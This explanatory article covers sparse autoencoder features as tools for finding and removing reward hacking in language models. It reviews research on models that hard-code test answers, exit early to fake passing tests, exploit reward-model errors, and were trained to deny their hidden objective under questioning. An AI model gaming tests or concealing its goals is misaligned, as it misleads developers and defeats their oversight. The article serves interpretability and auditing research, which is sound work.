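# Sparse autoencoder features for finding and removing reward hacking after training

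## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would it mean to find cheating in one?

Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so training also makes cheating more common when cheating raises the score, and the model can keep cheating after training ends.

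A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable topic or pattern in text, so some might respond to cheating. A developer who found such a feature could monitor it to catch cheating, and might be able to delete it to stop the cheating. Experiments have to test whether either works, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as finding a cheating feature.

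### Two reward hacks

Suppose someone asks a coding model for a function that reports whether a number is prime, but one of the supplied tests wrongly requires the function to answer that 7 is not prime. An honest solution fails that test, but a model can cheat by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created tasks like this by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered multi-file software tasks and 2.9% of a set of altered short programming problems.

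Some of this cheating may reflect how a model reads its instructions rather than a fixed habit. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from over 85% to 1% when the prompt told the model to stop and report flawed tests. Yet one of the prompts that produced the high rate asked only for a function that met the specification, not one that passed the tests, and told the model not to modify them.

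The same trick earns reward during training whenever the scorer only runs the tests. The training environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) was vulnerable to it and to a cruder hack, in which the program exits with a success code before any test can fail.

A chat model has no tests to pass, but it is often trained on scores from a reward model, which is itself trained to score answers as people would. Reward models make systematic errors, and a chat model can learn to exploit them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to do this. The resulting model writes that July has "31.0 days", puts population figures in brackets after the names of countries, and ends an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. This behavior is called reward-model sycophancy, which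 means doing whatever the model believes reward models score highly, even where the score is a known error. Their model is a model organism, meaning one deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test methods for finding it.

### Why the output may not give the cause

Anyone who reads the prime-number function will see the odd line about 7, but reading everything is difficult. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to monitor the transcripts, the monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks.

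A stray population figure is harder to judge, even for someone who notices it. It might come from a habit of the web text the model first learned from, a guess about what this user likes, or a learned error in the reward model, and the output would look the same in each case. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which tested a method on the same model, the errors the chat model exploits are artificial, so outside reviewers cannot detect them from outputs alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, says more generally that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that breaks when conditions change.

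Asking the model does not settle the matter either. When a user asked the chat model why it kept recommending documentaries, an earlier version blamed errors in reward models. A later version, trained against such confessions, answered that the documentaries were valuable suggestions. The later version therefore has a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but does not admit to when asked. In the baseline test that *Split Personality Training* repeated, it admitted to reward hacking 0% of the time. This shows that a model can hide such a goal under questioning, but it can't tell us how often ordinary models do so, because researchers trained this one to deny it.

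Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes reveals a hack, though how often seems to depend on the hack. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes from a review of the literature that models often state the plan when cheating takes several steps and some exploration, but frequently carry out more direct hacks without mentioning them. Hard-coding one answer is among the most direct hacks, so a model may not mention it. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the problem that models can hack without saying so.

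All of these checks are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change its internals. A developer who has the weights of a finished model can use white-box tools without repeating any training. For example, the developer can run the prompt again, record the activations, and examine them at the token where the model began to write its special case for 7.

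### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token after layer $\ell$, then

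$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell .$$

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms the information already at the current token. Each layer adds to what earlier layers wrote instead of overwriting it, so an early layer's output can remain available to much later layers.

Single entries of the vector rarely mean anything on their own. Most work on SAEs assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that $h$ is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions and the weight on each direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis and treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that models encode in curved or other non-linear ways. A related hypothesis,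 superposition, holds that a model represents many more concepts than the vector has dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and a measurement along one also includes small contributions from others.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Researchers collect a very large number of vectors $h$ from one place in the model, often the residual stream at a middle layer, and train two maps. The encoder turns $h$ into $M$ non-negative numbers, where $M$ is much larger than the dimension of $h$:

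$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, M .$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from a bias $b$ and one direction $d_i$ per dictionary entry:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i , \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat h .$$

A feature is one entry of this dictionary: the direction $d_i$ together with the number $f_i$ that gives its activity at a given token. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. Training minimises

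$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i \,\right] .$$

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the sum penalises feature activity. A large enough $\lambda$ drives most of the $f_i$ to exactly zero at any one token. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count does not change when an activation shrinks slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Researchers usually also fix each $d_i$ at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without activating fewer features, by making every $f_i$ small and every $d_i$ long.

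A toy case with two dimensions and three dictionary directions shows how the training loss trades accuracy against sparsity. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with no bias, and let $h = (3.0, 1.2)$. One description of $h$ uses $f_1 = 3.0$ and $f_2 = 1.2$ and is exact. Another uses $f_1 = 2$ and $f_3 = 1.5$, which gives $\hat h = (2.9, 1.2)$ and leaves an error of $(0.1, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.42 for the exact description and 0.36 for the inexact one, so training favours the inexact one. If $d_3$ is later found to be active when a model hard-codes answers, that feature exists in the dictionary partly because of how the loss weighs accuracy against sparsity.

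Two common variants change how the encoder reaches sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets a feature to zero unless its activation exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. Both leave the remaining activations at full size, whereas the penalty above shrinks every activation. Dictionaries can be large. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries of roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million features for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

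The loss has no term for meaning, so after training a person or another language model looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label such as "unit tests" or "chemistry terms". Kantamneni and colleagues stress that there is no ground truth for checking whether the features are the concepts a model really uses. Barez and colleagues report that retraining the same SAE from a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of the features. They also describe absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a narrower one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" if "short" has its own feature. A "special-casing a test" feature could likewise miss the kinds of special case that are common enough to have their own features.

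An SAE's features also depend on its training text. An SAE trained on ordinary conversation is unlikely to learn an entry for a rare form of cheating. If it doesn't, the cheating may still be present in $h$, but spread over several unrelated features or left in $\varepsilon$, where a search through feature labels would miss it.

### Probes, and what they need that an SAE does not

The simpler alternative is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict one property. It computes

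$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + c),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training picks $w$ and $c$ so that $p$ is high on cheating examples and low on honest ones. Simpler still is the difference-in-means direction, the mean activation on one class of examples minus the mean on another:

$$v = \mu_{\text{cheating}} - \mu_{\text{honest}} .$$

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the work involved. It used 103 long coding transcripts from Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on tasks with garbled tests. The model hacked successfully in 42 of them. Another language model labelled the text, roughly sentence by sentence, as hacking, declining to hack, or neither. Its labels agreed with human labels at an F1 score of 0.784 (F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms, and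 1 is perfect agreement). The final direction came from a training split of only 24 transcripts. So the method doesn't need many labels, but the labels are noisy and someone has to know what to label.

The main difference between the two methods is that a probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour, whereas an SAE is trained without labels and its features are interpreted afterwards. Labelled examples of hard-coded answers are easy to get, because a developer can generate them at will. Labelled examples of a hidden objective may be impossible to get, because nobody can label instances of a goal that nobody has thought of. Someone interpreting an SAE's features might still find such a goal by chance.

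The advantage is limited because someone still has to pick a handful of features out of many thousands. One common way is to compare average feature activations on cheating and honest examples, which requires labels. Another is to read the descriptions of the most active features and trust that they are accurate. An investigator with neither examples nor a suspicion of what to look for has to search a very long list of features.

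### Ablation and steering

To ablate a component or feature is to remove it from the model's computation and see what changes. For one SAE feature at one token, the edit is

$$h' = h - f_i\, d_i ,$$

and the model then carries on from $h'$. This is the same as setting $f_i$ to zero in the reconstruction and adding $\varepsilon$ back. Leaving the reconstruction error in place is important. If an experimenter fed $\hat h$ to the later layers instead, the model would also lose everything the SAE had failed to capture, and a drop in cheating might come from that loss.

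In the toy case, ablating the third feature turns $(3.0, 1.2)$ into $(2.1, 0)$. This removes the feature's contribution, but the reading along $d_3$ falls only from 2.76 to 1.26, because $d_1$ overlaps with $d_3$. Removing a feature is thus a milder edit than removing a direction, which would leave $h - (d_i \cdot h)\, d_i$ and so also remove anything else that lies along $d_i$.

Steering means changing activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. The basic form adds a fixed amount at every token, $h' = h + s\,v$, with a negative $s$ to push away from cheating. The direction $v$ can be a feature's $d_i$, a probe's weights or a difference in means. Meek and colleagues also use capping, which lowers the reading along $v$ to a threshold at tokens where it exceeds that threshold.

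### Active, predictive, causal

Finding cheating in a feature can mean showing that the feature is active during cheating, that it predicts cheating, or that it causes cheating. Each claim needs different evidence, and it is not always clear which one a report of a "reward hacking feature" supports.

Activity during cheating is the easiest evidence to show and the weakest. Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that is active where their chat model inserts a population figure, a needless decimal or a film recommendation, but in the original model, on ordinary conversations, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text. Timing can also mislead. When Meek and colleagues compared the directions for hacking and for declining to hack, the two overlapped substantially (a cosine similarity of 0.35), and both kinds of passage tended to come late in the reasoning, shortly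 before the model acted. A feature that represents being about to act would be active during almost every hack and almost every refusal to hack.

A feature predicts cheating if its value separates cheating from honest behaviour on examples that weren't used to choose it. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cheating example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the honest examples come from easy tasks with sound tests, a feature that only responds to broken tests will score well, but it will also flag a model that notices a broken test and reports it.

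A monitor only needs a feature that predicts cheating, but a repair needs one that affects how often the model cheats. Only changing the feature can test for that effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a probe for truthfulness to argue that the features most aligned with the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. A good geometric match can mislead even in a toy model whose true features are known. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a dictionary direction may match the right concept exactly while the encoder never activates it when the concept is present.

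Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity, sufficiency and specificity when interpreting an intervention on a feature. A feature is necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it alone produces the behaviour. The intervention is specific if it affects only behaviour related to the concept. Ablation could stop a model from hard-coding answers simply by leaving it unable to write working code, so its ordinary abilities need to be checked too. If ablation doesn't change the behaviour, the feature may still be involved, because a second feature may do the same job or later layers may offset the loss, which is known as self-repair.

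The causal claim also does not imply the others. To hard-code an answer, a model has to read the value that the test expects. It also has to read that value to check an honest solution against the test or to tell the user that the test is wrong. A feature that carries the expected value might be necessary for the hack but equally active in all three cases, which would make it useless as a detector and a poor target for deletion.

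## How does an investigator search a trained model for a cheating feature?

An investigator has to narrow a dictionary of many thousands of features down to a list that a person can read. Several studies of Llama 3.3 70B use the same public SAE, which has 65,536 features and was trained on layer 50 by the company Goodfire. The investigator can rank features by how active they are on suspicious text, contrast cheating responses with honest ones, or compare the trained model with the model it started from. Someone then has to read the texts on which each remaining feature fires and decide what it represents. These candidates still need a causal test.

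### Ranking features by activation

The simplest search runs the model on a text and adds up each feature's activation over a chosen set of tokens $T$:

$$S_i = \sum_{t \in T} f_i(t) .$$

The investigator reads the features with the highest total activation. This needs no labels or second model, but the results depend heavily on which text and tokens the investigator chooses. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested the method on a model with a planted reward-model sycophancy objective, using an SAE with one million features. On the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", a feature for reward-model errors ranked 6th at one well-chosen token and 37th when activations were summed over the whole sentence. An investigator who looked only at the full stop had to read almost 200 features before reaching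 a similar one. Summing over the sentence generally worked better than inspecting a single token, especially when the investigator didn't know which token to inspect.

Some investigators look at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, on the theory that the model stores information about the assistant's character there. Marks and colleagues found 83 features that were active on more than 90% of these tokens across 100 ordinary chats, including two about reward-model errors. They formed the theory after seeing one such feature at that token, so this result doesn't test it independently. Sheshadri and colleagues summed each feature's activations on the same token across the prompts in a training set and read the top 20 features. This led them to feature 30277, the one active on population figures and film recommendations.

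The other 81 features show the main weakness of this method: a high total may only mean that a feature is active in nearly every conversation. Changing the ranking rule may not help much. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which searched for models that deliberately underperform, ranked features both by mean activation and by how often they reached the top ten. The two lists were similar. Its investigators also looked specifically for features related to hedging, failure and refusal.

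Ranking features by total activation can miss hard-coded answers, because the special case may take up only a few tokens in a long program. A feature that fires strongly on those tokens alone can have a smaller total than one that fires weakly on every line of code.

### Contrasting cheating with honest responses

A contrast removes features that are active everywhere, since they are equally active in both groups. The investigator summarises each feature's activity in a response as one number $a_i$ and computes

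$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,\text{cheating}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{honest}}}{s_i} ,$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation within the groups. Statisticians call this Cohen's $d$, and by convention 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used it to look for features of reasoning, with worked-out solutions in one group and other text in the other. They set $a_i$ to the feature's highest activation anywhere in the text and kept the top 100 features. Taking the maximum preserves a feature that fires at a single token, which an average over a long response would dilute.

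*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applied a similar contrast to reward hacking. It trained SAEs on process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and picked features by t-statistic (the difference in mean activation between reward-hacking and normal samples, divided by its standard error). The top-ranked features had clearly different average activations in the two groups. But in the layer whose training the paper describes, about 3,600 features were active at once on average, so any one of them may not be very specific.

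Contrasting two groups requires labels, as a probe does, and it returns every feature that differs between the groups, whatever the reason. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) instead ranks features by gradient to estimate how much editing each one would change the output.

### Comparing the trained model with other models

If training introduced the cheating, the model from before that training should lack it. An investigator who has both models can give them the same text, encode both sets of activations with one SAE, and look for features whose activity has changed. This method requires the earlier model but no labelled examples of cheating. An SAE trained only on the earlier model is unlikely to have learned a direction that later training created.

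A crosscoder avoids that problem by learning one dictionary for both models at once. Each feature gets a decoder direction in each model, and training may have added a feature if its direction is long in the trained model but close to zero in the base model. However, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points to earlier evidence that the training objective favours shared features, because they help reconstruct both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes existing crosscoders as too insensitive to recover subtle changes from fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues briefly tried another way of comparing stages of training and found it ineffective, but they did not study it closely enough to be confident.

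Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a model with a panel of other models instead. They train one shared dictionary on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and interpret its features once. For a new model they run the panel on the same text to get the shared feature activations $z$, then fit a linear map $D$ that predicts the new model's activations from them. The remainder is

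$$r = h - D z ,$$

and a second SAE trained on $r$ looks for features that the panel does not account for.

Wu and Che planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. In their atlas, a feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. For Mistral they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, whose best matching features ranked 12th and 9th. An investigator who read the top 20 features would therefore have found the objective with any of the three methods. However, the ranking came from comparing transcripts that showed the planted objective with matched controls, and someone investigating an unknown objective would not have those transcripts. Suppressing the top six directions while the model wrote cut the planted behaviour from 100% to 0% and left the controls unchanged, although such edits can make answers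 generic.

An atlas has a particular problem with reward hacking because a fault that every panel model shares counts as normal. If all four models had learned to special-case tests, the shared dictionary could reconstruct that behavior, leaving little trace of it in the remainder. An unusual feature is also not necessarily a fault. In an unmodified Qwen model, the remainder contained a group of features about emergency powers and the suspension of media during unrest. Wu and Che note that a panel with models trained more like Qwen might have absorbed these features.

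### Reading texts to label a feature

Investigators label a feature from the passages that activate it most, so the label depends on which texts they have. Planted objectives make labelling easier. The model that Marks and colleagues studied was trained partly on documents that described the reward-model errors, so a feature that fired on those documents was easy to recognise. A model that learned to cheat by trial and error might have no such documents in its training data.

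The SAE's training data also affects the quality of its features. Marks and colleagues got better features for reward-model errors from an SAE trained only on the pretraining text, which included those documents, than from SAEs also trained on chat data. This surprised them because the mixture was still 96.6% pretraining text. They suggest that even a little chat data may cause an SAE to merge different aspects of the assistant into one broad feature.

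A feature's label can fit all the passages that activate it most and still be wrong. Ma and colleagues tested candidate reasoning features by inserting a few of the words that most activated each one into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidates became active. For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature met all the criteria, though the definition was strict, since a reasoning feature had to stay active under any rewording that kept the logic.

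Their explanation is that the sparsity penalty favours simple cues. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue of size 1 along one direction, plus variation of total size 1 spread over 100 other directions, about 0.1 in each. With a perfect dictionary and $\lambda = 0.4$, minimising the loss subtracts 0.2 from every coefficient and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps 0.8 of its size. Ma and colleagues prove a bound under which at most 5.4% of the variation's squared size remains on average. A model can special-case a test in many ways, but it may often write similar words just before doing so. A feature could then represent those words and miss a cheat phrased differently.

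### A search through 3,573 pairs of responses

Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up an earlier search of this kind on the model that Sheshadri and colleagues built. That search used 3,573 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, with one response concealing the model's objective and the other confessing it. It ran the model on the text of each response, without the preceding conversation, and averaged the layer-50 activations over the tokens. It then encoded the average with the public SAE and ran a t-test on each feature to compare concealment with confession.

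A t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the feature's true average were the same in both groups. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, testing 65,536 features would produce about 3,277 false positives even if none of them differed. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7} .$$

This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Forty-three features passed.

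Bonferroni is strict and can discard real differences. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) instead limits the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The method compares each feature with a synthetic copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection to the labels. With a target of 10% false positives, it picked 129 of 512 features as informative about whether a film review was positive. But those 512 were the most active of 32,768, and selecting by activity could drop a rare cheating feature before testing begins.

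The concealment analysis also has some errors. It lists feature 4028 as significant with a p-value of $4.47 \times 10^{-6}$, about six times the threshold. The write-up describes paired t-tests, which look at the difference within each pair, but the code runs unpaired ones, as Hoffend later acknowledges. When the two responses in a pair are similar, the unpaired test is less likely to find a significant difference, so the mistake probably made the analysis miss some features, not add false ones. The code also counts differences in both directions, so some of the 43 features that the write-up presents as concealment features could be more active in confessions.

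With thousands of responses, a very small difference can pass the threshold. Feature 6725 has the smallest p-value of those listed, about $5 \times 10^{-30}$, but at this sample size that corresponds to a Cohen's $d$ of only about 0.27. If the activations were roughly normally distributed, the feature's AUC would be about 0.58, barely better than guessing. The analysis is strong evidence that the averages differ, but it doesn't show that any single feature could serve as a detector.

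Averaging before encoding probably hid the most specific features. Suppose a feature's value before the ReLU is 3 at one token and −1 at the other nineteen. Encoding each token and then averaging gives 0.15, but averaging first gives −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero. Only 54 features had p-values below 0.001, whereas chance alone would produce about 66 if all 65,536 varied. Most features were probably zero on every averaged vector and so had no p-value. The method therefore favours features of general tone over features that mark one suspicious phrase. The labels in the earlier analysis are consistent with this. Feature 6725 is active on stock phrases about being an AI language model, and feature 53054 is active on praise for the question followed by a change of subject.

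The difference disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation. The earlier analysis took this to mean that the concealment pattern is confined to the response, but dilution could also explain it. Both members of a pair share the same prompt, so if the response makes up a tenth of the tokens, averaging over the whole conversation shrinks the difference between them roughly tenfold. The variation between conversations remains, and an unpaired test treats it as noise.

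A further control compared responses that exploit reward-model errors with responses that do not. The concealment features did not differ between the two groups, so they do not identify the reward hacking itself.

### When the features appear in training

An investigator can run the same pairs through earlier versions of the model. The table shows each feature's average activation on concealing responses minus its average on confessing ones. The column for the original Llama comes from the earlier analysis, and the other columns come from Hoffend.

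| Feature | Original model | After documents about reward-model errors | After training to exploit them | After training to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Comparing the final model with the original helps separate what training added from what any Llama model would show on the same text. Feature 33404 shows almost no difference in the original model, so training seems to have caused the difference in the final model. Feature 57634 shows a larger difference in the original than in the final model, so its difference existed before training. Feature 57634 also did not pass the Bonferroni threshold.

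Hoffend concludes that the two deflection features, 53054 and 6725, appear only after the model is trained to conceal. That fits 6725 well but 53054 less well, because the original model already showed half of 53054's final difference. This difference vanished after training on the documents and came back later. The follow-up has no column for the original model, so the pattern is easy to overlook.

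Feature 33404 is harder to interpret. Hoffend suggests it may be a crude signal to hide something, because its difference is largest after the document stage. But Sheshadri and colleagues easily got confessions from the model at that stage by questioning it with an automated red-teaming system.

Another problem with the last column is that its pairs come from the dataset that trained the model to conceal, with the concealing response as the preferred one. The features might therefore respond to text that training had rewarded, and testing whether they respond to concealment in general would require new pairs. The analysis also did not ablate any features, so it does not show whether the model would confess without them.

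### Differences that are not about cheating

Correcting for multiple tests guards against chance differences, but two groups of responses can also differ for real reasons that have nothing to do with cheating. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) describe a clear example in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They labeled 1,000 solutions that had earned high reward in reinforcement learning as good reasoning, and 1,000 that had earned low reward as bad reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as the model processed these solutions.

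They measured how well the features separated the groups with a silhouette score. For one example it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} ,$$

where $a$ is the average distance to examples in the same group and $b$ the average distance to the other group. A mean near 1 indicates tight, well-separated groups, and a mean near 0 indicates that they overlap. With all the features, the score was 0.005. After Nagilla and colleagues kept only features that individually separated the groups and projected them into a low-dimensional map, it rose to 0.79. Much of that rise comes from the procedure, since they chose features for separating these examples and then measured separation on the same examples.

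Controls suggested that wording, length and formatting could explain the difference more simply. A classifier that saw only word and phrase frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text. Another reached 0.70 using only length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the solution had a boxed final answer. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A general-purpose SAE that had not been trained on these solutions scored 0.012 with all its features, and only 0.02 when the researchers used the 50 that differed most.

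Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete, but the evidence for "mostly" is not decisive. The AUC of 0.70 has a spread of 0.20 either way, and the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and answer formatting, so other differences in wording must contribute. They also did not train the same SAE on unfiltered solutions, which would have shown whether selecting by reward mattered. The controls do show that much of the separation was available from the text, without the model's activations.

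The concealment pairs need the same check. Sheshadri and colleagues produced the concealing responses by telling the model never to mention reward models or studies of AI, and to claim that its quirks were harmless. They sampled the confessions without those instructions, so a filter for the words "reward model" would probably separate the two groups better than any of the 43 features.

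## Have features exposed hidden objectives in audits?

In most of the searches described so far, the researchers already knew the fault, because they had planted it themselves or had sorted responses into cheating and honest ones. An auditor instead receives a trained model and some tools, and has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with the model. Researchers test auditing methods with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

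### The auditing game of 2025

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that they had secretly trained for reward-model sycophancy. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later test on the same kind of model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An auditor wins only by finding the single motivation behind the habits.

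*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model detected its hidden objective. The teams had various tools, so their success rate doesn't measure how much the SAE contributed.

The SAE also had an advantage that most audits would lack. Sheshadri and colleagues, who later replicated the model, note that the SAE in the original game had been trained on the synthetic documents used to plant the objective. Those documents repeatedly describe reward-model errors, which makes an SAE more likely to learn a feature for them. In an audit of an ordinary model, nobody knows which documents to include, or whether any such documents exist. An auditor who has the documents could also find them with a keyword search.

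Anthropic makes a similar point about its earlier experiments. Interpretability tools enabled auditors to win by helping them trace the odd behaviour to the training data. In practice, such data might be extremely rare, or the behaviour might not come from any specific data.

### A public copy of the model

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a publicly downloadable version of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Each of its three training stages affects what an auditor could find.

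The first stage trained the model on documents that described 52 reward-model errors and credited their discovery to an invented Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and Python variables written in the wrong style. Some of the errors could do real harm, such as penalising health answers that encourage the user to see a doctor. At this point, training had not yet rewarded the model for exploiting the errors.

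The second stage trained the model to exploit the errors in the Oxford study. Marks and colleagues had used reinforcement learning here, but Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They sampled six answers to each prompt. For four of them, they told the model to maximise a reward model's score and started its planning with a line about exploiting those errors. A language model then scored each answer by the number of errors it exploited. The two highest-scoring answers became the preferred ones and the two lowest-scoring became the rejected ones.

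For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the two may differ. The loss depends on how the two answers compare, so the model learns mainly from what distinguishes them.

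Sheshadri and colleagues held out five errors from DPO training, removing every example that exploited one of them or offered a chance to. They wrote 100 prompts for each held-out error and for each of five errors used in training. DPO made the model exploit both groups more often. This is their main evidence that the model has an objective and not just a collection of habits, since its training included no answers that exploited a held-out error.

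The result depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out errors less often than it had after training on the documents. They suspect their filter missed some examples where the answer could have exploited a held-out error but didn't. Imitating those answers would teach the model not to exploit such errors, whereas DPO would not, because neither the preferred nor the rejected answer exploited them.

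The model had also read about all five held-out errors in the first stage. A stricter test used preferences absent from its training. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models liked, for example, bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. If the model were sycophantic toward reward models, it should use more bullet points than when the article attributed the preference to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. The Llama model showed only a small increase, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In the original Haiku model, the corresponding gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model may therefore have learned something narrower than reward-model sycophancy, such as exploiting the errors in one particular study.

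The third stage trained the model not to confess. Claude invented questioning strategies and carried them out over several turns. It could sometimes prefill the model's reply, meaning write its opening words. DPO then trained the model to prefer answers that concealed the objective over answers that revealed it. Concealment is also part of the planted objective, because one of the 52 errors is that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour.

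Prompting stopped working after this stage. In 100 new conversations per setting, the confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner could use prefills or already knew the errors. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two methods that avoid asking the assistant directly. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a text about an assistant whose strange behaviour has an unstated root cause. Both had exposed the objective at earlier stages but essentially failed after this one. Marks and colleagues had extracted information about reward-model errors from 1.2% and 11.4% of samples with the same two methods, so the public copy seems harder to expose this way than the original.

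### Feature 30277

After trying prompting, Sheshadri and colleagues turned to the public Goodfire SAE, whose training data included none of the planted documents, and picked out feature 30277. On chat transcripts, this feature fires where the model exploits an error. Examples include the population figures, decimals and film recommendations mentioned earlier, as well as encouraging the user to vote and turning a contrast into a list of comparisons. The feature also fires on the planted documents, where they mention the Oxford study and where they describe the individual errors. Sheshadri and colleagues take this to suggest that one mechanism underlies the different habits, and that the model has connected them with what it read about reward models.

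The evidence for a shared mechanism is the stronger of the two. The feature's original association with chemistry and other technical text might explain why it responds to needless decimals, but it hardly explains why it responds to film recommendations or voting. Training seems to have given the feature a new role. Only an ablation could show whether the habits depend on the feature.

The feature's connection with the documents is less clear. In the original model, it already fires on text about machine learning, which is the subject of the documents, so it might fire on them even before training. Running both models on the documents would show how much of the response came from training. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the feature may have become attached to exploiting reward models because it was already associated with AI.

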